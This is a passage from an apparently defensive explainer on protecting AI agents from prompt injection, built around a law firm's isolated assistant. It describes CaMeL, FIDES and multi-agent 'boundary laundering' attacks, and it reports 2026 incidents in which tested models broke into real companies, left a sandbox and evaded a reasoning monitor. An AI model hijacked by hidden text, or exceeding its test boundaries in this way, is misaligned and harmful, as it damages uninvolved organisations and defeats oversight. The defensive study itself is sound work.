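The quarantined model may try to follow an instruction in the email to forward the client's file, but it can't forward anything. The privileged model could forward the file, but it never receives the email or the summary.

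Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. Any other output might carry the hidden instruction.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model can also write a message that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

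### A fixed program and a record of where values came from

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so a hidden instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

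A message can leak private data even when it goes to the correct recipient. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent replies to an attacker's email, and the quarantined model also has the user's private notes. A hidden instruction makes the model quote the notes in the reply.

The DeepMind researchers published CaMeL in 2025 to fix this. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and the system works as follows:

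1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this from the request alone, without reading any documents.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It calls the tools and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
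4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The mail tool might accept a recipient only from a trusted source, and otherwise ask the user.

In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter would pause for confirmation. A hidden instruction can't add a step to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it can only change the value of a variable, and the policies then control where that value may go.

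The quarantined model can be fairly small, because extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. Willison points out that a user could run it on their own device and rent a stronger planning model in the cloud. If the law firm did this with its isolated node, the cloud provider would never receive a contract. But the provider would still receive the lawyer's questions, and a question about leaving a supply contract by December is also confidential.

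Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but somebody has to write its policies and keep them up to date. If the policies require approval too often, people will stop reading the requests, as happened with the permission prompts in Claude Code.

### Labels that limit what may be combined

Microsoft's FIDES hides less from the planning model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

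readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

so only people who may read both may read the result.

Suppose only the lawyer and the client may read a memo that gives the client's lowest price, while the lawyer, the client and the supplier may all read the supplier's latest email. A draft based on both may go to the client but not to the supplier. This rule would stop the supplier from hiding instructions in the email in white text to obtain the lowest price through the next draft. It would also block an honest counter-offer based on the memo, so the lawyer would have to release those drafts by hand.

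FIDES can enforce two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if it chose the action based on trusted data, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The first policy is very restrictive for an ordinary agent, because everything the agent does after reading one stranger's email counts as untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both CaMeL and FIDES use Willison's pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planner's input, which allows more flexible policies. FIDES stores a tool's result under a name only if the result's label is stricter than the label of the text the planner already has.

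The planner's next step sometimes depends on what a stored email contains. FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model for an answer from a limited set, such as yes or no to whether the email requests a meeting. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can allow the planner to act on that answer.

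Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The completion figures are averages over the four settings without attacks.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
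| Agent that hides all tool results, with policy checks | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent under the same policy checks. Its rate was 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. A better model narrows the gap. OpenAI's o1 raised completion of the travel tasks under FIDES from 41% to 68%.

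The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and discounted those where the policy allowed the action, the scoring was wrong or the attack changed only text. An attack that produced a wrong notice period would change only text, so it would be discounted too. The researchers also marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a law firm would have to work out for itself which fields a stranger can write to.

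FIDES follows data that the agent copies or combines, but it doesn't fully track what the agent's decisions reveal. If an agent sends a routine message only when a client's file mentions a merger, the recipient learns about the merger from the message's arrival. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for all the programs an agent might write.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) add that untrusted text can influence an agent even after it has been reworded, and through memory that lasts between sessions. Their tracking system, NeuroTaint, detected more of these flows than FIDES on their own 400-scenario benchmark. It analyses an agent's activity offline, so it is better suited to finding a leak afterwards than to blocking one.

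### Six patterns and a Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can do less, and they describe six ways to do so.

| Pattern | How it works | What hidden text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through the results, because the model doesn't read them |
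| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a checked answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Change the stored values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
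| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Act through any untrusted results that remain in the input |

Map-reduce would suit a law firm that wants to find every contract with a notice period over sixty days. Hidden instructions in one contract could keep that contract off the list, but they couldn't affect the answers about the others. Context minimisation addresses attacks in the user's own prompt. If a lawyer pastes in a stranger's prompt, an attack in it could defeat the other patterns, since they treat the user's request as trusted.

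Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property is broader and also covers an assistant that overwrites a lawyer's draft without sending anything to anyone.

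The firm's assistant has all three properties. The firm could restrict the third by letting the assistant send mail only to approved recipients, or only after a lawyer has read the message. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. It might research a supplier on the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the client's files.

Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't cover less severe results of an injection, such as misinformation in the answer. The wrong notice period is misinformation of this kind.

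### The poisoned contract under CaMeL

Suppose the firm rebuilds its assistant along the lines of CaMeL. On 15 November, a lawyer asks for the last day on which the client can give notice and still leave the supply contract by 31 December. The lawyer also wants the assistant to email that date to the client. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a program like this one:

```
clause   = search_contracts(client, "termination")
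days     = ask_reader("How many days' notice?", clause, whole_number)
last_day = 31 December - days
send_mail(to = firm_directory(client), text = template(last_day))
show_lawyer(last_day, clause)
```

The reader is the quarantined model, and the supplier's white text reaches it in the second line. The reader may obey the text completely, but most of what the supplier might want is now impossible:

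- The reader can't email the client's file to an outside address. It has no mail tool, and the program takes the client's address from the firm's own directory.
- It can't open another client's files or change a saved draft, because the program contains no such step.
- It can't save an instruction for a later session, for the same reason.
- It can't slip the client's lowest price into the email as text, because it may return only a whole number, which the program uses to calculate a date for a fixed template.

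The reader can still return 90 instead of 30. The program checks that 90 is a whole number and subtracts it from 31 December. The correct last day is 1 December, but the program calculates 2 October, which is more than six weeks in the past. The client receives this date in an email from its own lawyers and stays in the contract.

A stricter policy that refused to send the client any value from untrusted text would block the true date as well as the false one, because the supplier helped to write the contract. FIDES can label data with the set of people who may have written it, but almost every answer about a negotiated contract would then list the supplier as a possible author.

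The program's last line offers some protection, because it shows the lawyer the clause as the ingestion program extracted it. Extraction removes the white formatting, so a lawyer who reads the clause can spot the extra sentence. The program would be better if it showed the clause first and sent the email only after the lawyer approved.

Summaries are harder to protect than dates. If the lawyer asks for an overview of a dispute with the supplier, the reader has to return free text, which neither a number check nor a template can protect. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary even though the agent follows its policy. The lawyer would notice an empty summary but would probably miss that a summary had left out the client's best argument.

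### Can the firm trust anything the reader returns?

In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler says there is no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and still trust its output. CaMeL and FIDES are less strict and let a program use some of that output once it has passed a check.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Brauchler makes an exception for data that ordinary code has converted to a safe type or matched against a fixed list. In his example, a model reads a product description that an attacker may have written and suggests how many units to buy. If the model can return only a whole number, the worst result is a wrong quantity, so the user should confirm the number before buying.

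A value can be safe to process and still be false. The number 90 can't contain an instruction, so the privileged model could read it without being hijacked. Code can also confirm that the number lies between 0 and 365, but not that it matches the contract. This supports Brauchler's position on whether a value is true and his exception on whether it can hijack the model. Checked data flows protect the firm's tools from the supplier's text, but the lawyer still has to check the facts against the contract.

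Even a single bit can be dangerous if the program lets it trigger a serious action. Suppose a program sends a termination letter whenever the reader answers "yes" when asked whether the supplier has breached the contract. A false "yes" would end the contract without any hidden command reaching the privileged model. The firm should therefore consider the worst result each answer could cause, as well as the answer's format.

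Brauchler also argues that developers should never use one language model to check another's output, because an attacker can manipulate both. Puri, Mohammadi and colleagues, in *Shifting AI Security to the Left*, propose a design for ServiceNow, a business software company, that relies in part on such a check. They call it "soft airgapping", although it separates information inside an application and doesn't disconnect a network. A minimizer removes sensitive data from the input. A quarantined model then uses tools in isolation, and a "firewall" model cleans the quarantined model's output before the rest of the system uses it.

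This design gives a weaker guarantee than Willison's pattern, because the quarantined model has tools and a well-worded attack might get past the firewall model. But it lets free text through, which a rule that accepts only numbers and lists would block.

Puri and colleagues also describe a strict version for software that recommends responses to security incidents. This version converts outside text into structured fields before the main model reads it. They report that it blocked every attack they observed without making the recommendations worse. It works well for incident reports because their fields are predictable. The law firm could use it for invoices, but a contract dispute often depends on exact wording, which the conversion would discard.

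### Work that nobody can plan in advance

Some tasks can't have a fixed program because the instructions are in the untrusted text. If a lawyer tells the assistant to do whatever the client asks in today's email, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, calls this a fundamental limitation of strict separation.

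Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to look at the data before it can choose its steps. It does in 20 of the 97 tasks, including 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were intentional, because reading an untrusted file lowered the trust level and the policy then blocked payments based on that file. Limited answers help if a developer can list the possible actions beforehand, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the email.

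Filters also do worst on open-ended tasks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against attacks that a language model rewrote over six rounds, with only each version's success or failure as feedback. On GPT-4o mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. It let through 17% when the user had specified the whole task and 54% when the user had left the choice of action to the document. In the second case, an attacker can disguise an instruction as an ordinary item on a to-do list.

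CaMeL gave the best protection overall in these tests, but it reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. Two other defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Attacks on them succeeded no more than 11% of the time, even on open-ended tasks. They may be a reasonable compromise where an occasional failure is tolerable. ROPE is Ma and colleagues' own system, so its result needs independent confirmation.

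CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which notes that the model has to write a program that is usually longer than an ordinary tool request.

Several groups are trying to recover some of the lost tasks. When a plan breaks FIDES's policies, the system tries another plan or stops, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). *APPA* (2026) instead uses its policies to guide the agent towards a permitted way of continuing. In its tests, the agent completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The true success rate for attacks like those tested could still be about 0.2%, and the result doesn't cover other kinds of attack. The corresponding author works for Archestra, a vendor, which is another reason to wait for outside tests.

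### When one agent reports to another

Splitting work among several agents can undo the separation. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted text and returning only structured facts, but this fails if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than the original text.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed how this can happen even if every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a group of three agents to send a colleague named Julie a Slack message summarizing job applications.

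1. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. Its plan didn't change.
2. A coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise the applications. Its plan didn't change either.
3. The coordinating agent put the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

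Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable to boundary laundering for some user requests.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions that the receiving agent's privileged model may read, and the other carries values that the model can refer to only by name. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the first channel. Data can still determine which of the planned steps an agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

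On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%), account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so a better attacker might have succeeded.

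Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested task completion on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for groups of agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. For a strong model, most of the loss therefore comes from using CaMeL, and connecting the agents safely adds little.

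The researchers switched off all policies on data for these tests, so the results show whether an attacker could change an agent's plan, not whether false values got through. A sub-agent's report of a ninety-day notice period would pass through either channel.

The law firm faces the same problem if a second assistant on its ordinary network reads drafts from the air-gapped node. CaMeL's tags exist only while its interpreter is running, and a Word file on a portable drive doesn't carry them. Unless the firm can transfer the tags with the file, the second assistant should treat every draft as if the supplier had written it.

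## How do isolated deployments fail in practice, and what does isolation cost?

A boundary protects the law firm only if it is actually in place. In several of the best-documented failures of 2026, AI models ran on machines that had a working internet connection, though everyone believed they were offline. Other failures came from helper services that could reach more than their owners intended and software that acted on a stranger's file before the user had agreed to trust it.

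### Machines that everyone thought were offline

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a simulated company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so they depend heavily on the isolation of the test network. Irregular, the security company that worked with RAND on model weights, builds such tests for several developers.

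Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six test runs in which Claude models that lacked that isolation broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found the six in July when it reviewed 141,006 runs. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

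The six runs came from three scenarios. In one, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords rather than advanced hacking.

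OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had attacked a real website during Irregular's tests for the same reasons, an open connection and a matching name. Meta disclosed a similar case. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. That may be true of the matching name, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts found Irregular's account incomplete and that it didn't give the total number of incidents.

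The problem went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the July review had missed because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

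Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks that are part of the test, so ordinary monitoring software raises alarms constantly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

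The law firm could easily make the same mistake. Its assistant has no instructions to attack anything, so a forgotten internet connection might go unnoticed until the assistant followed a hidden instruction to use it.

### Too much reach and too much trust

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment through a helper service that could reach more than intended. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* discusses the incident. Any node with a permitted connection carries some risk of this kind. The law firm's node can contact only a few services, but each of those has its own connections.

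The Claude Code flaws of 2025 and early 2026 had a different cause. Developers who download someone else's project also download its settings file, which can contain hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments). Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a new folder, but Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which the program acted on the folder's contents before the user had agreed.

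In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point described flaws of this kind that they had found. The table combines severity scores from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* with repair dates from BeyondMachines.

| What the project's settings controlled | What an attacker could do | Severity, out of 10 | Fixed |
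|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Run commands on the user's computer | 8.7 | September 2025 |
| Connections to outside tools | Run commands on the user's computer | 8.7 | October 2025 |
| The address of Anthropic's service | Receive the user's access key | 5.3 | January 2026 |

Accounts of the first flaw differ. *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026) reports that the hooks ran just after the user accepted the trust prompt but before any further confirmation, whereas Anthropic says they ran before the prompt appeared. Declining the prompt would have protected the user in the paper's account but not in Anthropic's, where opening the project was enough to run the hooks.

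The third flaw's lower score may understate the danger to a company. Check Point warns that one stolen key could let an attacker read, change or delete files that a whole team shares.

Anthropic fixed this by waiting until the user accepts the prompt before reading or running a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet. The law firm's ingestion program can't wait for consent because it opens every attachment before a lawyer sees it, so the firm has to rely on the sandbox around the program.

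### Did the standard parts hold?

In the Cowork theft, Anthropic's standard isolation software held, but the proxy it had built itself failed. Anthropic concludes from incidents like this that a company should be wary of components it builds itself. The Claude Code flaws fit the pattern, since the mistake was in Anthropic's own start-up sequence. So do the Irregular cases, in which no model had to defeat a sandbox. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found no model that had broken through its sandbox software, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used.

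This is weaker evidence for standard components than it looks, because attackers use the easiest route, and they don't need to attack a hypervisor if the proxy will pass the file along. Standard components have flaws too, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count of published container escapes showed. Anthropic doesn't seem to rely on these components' record either. It has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation, and it gets pre-release models to try to break out of its virtualisation software.

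The Cowork proxy also followed its rule correctly, so a well-tested commercial proxy with the same rule would have let the upload through too. The law firm should still choose standard components, because other people have already found many of their bugs, but it should spend most of its review time on the rules and connections unique to its own setup.

### Better sandboxes or stronger models?

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a commentary by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but developers say much the same about the Irregular cases. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Constantin likewise treats one misconfigured environment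 as a problem of managing suppliers rather than as evidence that four laboratories lost control of their models.

The other view is that stronger models need stronger boundaries. OpenAI says the security around models has to advance with their capabilities. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says that OpenAI's sandbox was insufficient for the model inside it and that such a test belongs on an air-gapped network.

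The first view fits the Irregular cases, where one working firewall rule would have been enough. The second fits the Hugging Face incident better, because the models got past an existing boundary. Irregular accepts part of each view. It thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but perhaps not once models are stronger.

The same configuration mistake does more harm as models improve. A much weaker model with the same internet connection would probably have found the real website but failed to break in, whereas Irregular says most leading models found that site easy to exploit. Anthropic used to regard a test with only fictional data as fairly safe, but now says a capable agent is a threat even where there is nothing valuable to steal.

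Stronger isolation can't help when the task requires a connection. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The prompt named the systems that the models could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

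The models were an unreliable second barrier. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it partly withdrew that judgement, because the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the software-library incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. When researchers reran parts of the incident in which a model had stopped on its own, it usually continued the attack.

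Anthropic's new live monitoring software reliably caught the behaviour in tests, but a separate monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the software-library incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

### What the firm gives up

Isolation hides a node from defenders as well as attackers. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of a break-in. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The whole machine looks like a single opaque process from the outside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

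The law firm could install monitoring software inside its node. That software could read client files and would need a connection to send its alerts, so it would add to both the trusted computing base and the attack surface.

Faults are harder to repair inside a boundary, so people move things out of it. Anthropic moved Cowork's control loop out of the virtual machine after the start-up failures, and it also moved out the local tool servers, which are small programs that connect the assistant to other software. These servers had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it updated, and some needed a database on the host computer anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

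An air-gapped node also gets its updates late. If the law firm carries updates across once a month, a repair published on a random day waits about 15 days on average. The delay matters less for flaws that an attacker can exploit only over the internet, because the node isn't connected to it. But isolation doesn't make the delay any safer for a flaw in the program that reads PDFs, because the supplier can still send PDFs. The firm should carry those repairs across as soon as they appear.

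Documents arrive late too, which can cause wrong answers without any attacker being involved. Suppose staff copy the week's mail to the node every Friday, and on Monday the client and the supplier sign an amendment extending the notice period from thirty days to sixty. Until Friday, the assistant will answer "thirty days" and cite a genuine contract. Printing the date of the last import above every answer would at least let lawyers see which mail to check themselves.

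Isolation makes AI developers' tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. According to Semafor, it has nevertheless cut off all internet access for the models it tests. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to break into or interfere with American government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company has stopped running some public evaluations and moved others to offline versions.

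Stronger isolation also takes staff time. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A law firm would spend far less, but probably also mostly on staff time. The slowdown from confidential computing is easier to plan for, because the firm can measure it before buying anything.

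### How to test a boundary

The best way to check whether a node is offline is to try to connect to something from inside it. Waiting for a model to misbehave takes too long. If an open connection leads to an incident in one run out of 10,000, it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A script that tries to load an outside web page would find the open connection on its first attempt.

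The law firm's node has no remote shell, so staff would build the test into the node's image and run it at every start. It should run with the same permissions as the assistant's tools and try to:

- open an unlisted website, first by name and then by numeric address
- look up an unlisted domain name, since the lookup itself can carry data out
- contact a lawyer's laptop and the cloud provider's internal management addresses
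- read a folder that the tools have no permission to open
- contact the mail relay, which should work

The last attempt guards against a test that passes only because the network is down. The firm should also check that its logs record the blocked attempts. Its office server can withhold the key to the search index until the node passes.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox's settings and then try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. The law firm could run this test on a copy of its node that holds no client files. A failed attempt would show only that this model didn't find a way out, so the firm should repeat the test when it installs a more capable one.

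Testers should also write prompts that still hold if the boundary is missing. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection on, the first is still a valid instruction, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated.

Connection tests don't reveal what an approved service can do, because the connection to it is supposed to work. Somebody has to check what each approved service can reach, and on whose behalf.

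| Approved service | What it may be able to reach | What the firm should check |
|---|---|---|
| Mail relay | Any mailbox in the world | It accepts only recipients whom a lawyer has approved |
| Document archive | Every client's files | The node can read only the files it needs |
| Log collector | An outside monitoring company | Logs contain no client text, and nobody can send commands back |
| Server that builds new images | Public software libraries | The running node can't send it requests |

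The firm should repeat both kinds of check whenever it changes the image, a firewall rule or an approved service. It should also repeat them on a schedule, because the outside world changes too. Irregular points out that people constantly register new domains, so an invented company name that was safe last year may belong to a real company today.

### A scoring scheme for sandboxes

A buyer can't easily run these tests on every product before choosing one. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which its author published in March 2026, tries to make sandboxes comparable. It gives each product two scores on each of seven layers. Strength runs from 0 to 4:

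- 0 means no protection.
- 1 means that a program can simply ignore the limit.
- 2 means that other software enforces it.
- 3 means that the operating system's kernel enforces it and the program can't undo it.
- 4 means that the thing to protect isn't in the sandbox at all.

The other score, granularity, runs from 0 to 3 and measures how finely an administrator can set the limits. The scheme also records which systems each product runs on. The table shows the published strength scores for two products, and for the first product combined with a tool called Warden.

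| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | E2B with Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Limits on memory, disk and processor use | 4 | None | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control of harmful actions | None | 2 | 2 |
| Records of what the agent did | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The scheme also lists seven threats and the layers that defend against each. According to TechRadar, the scheme treats data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B runs the agent in a strong virtual machine but fails because the agent can read its own passwords. It passes when combined with Warden, which raises the credentials score to 2. georgebuilds argues that the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords, gives a false sense of security.

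For a combination of products, the scheme uses the higher score on each layer. This assumes the second product controls everything the first one lets through, which a buyer would have to confirm. It also ignores any new connections the second product adds.

The scheme is still at version 1.0 and awaiting community review. It covers 26 products, but TechRadar reports that nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The project includes a probe that buyers can run on a real sandbox, and they should use it because documentation can be wrong. Documentation for Irregular's test environments, for example, would presumably have described them as offline.

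A good score wouldn't rule out every theft. Cowork kept the user's passwords outside its virtual machine and limited files and network addresses, so it would probably have passed the data-theft rule even though PromptArmor's attack was still possible. According to TechRadar's commentary, the scheme also doesn't score how quickly a warning reaches a person or what happens after the boundary fails. The law firm would have to decide how to handle both, including who may switch off the node on a Sunday night and which passwords to replace first.
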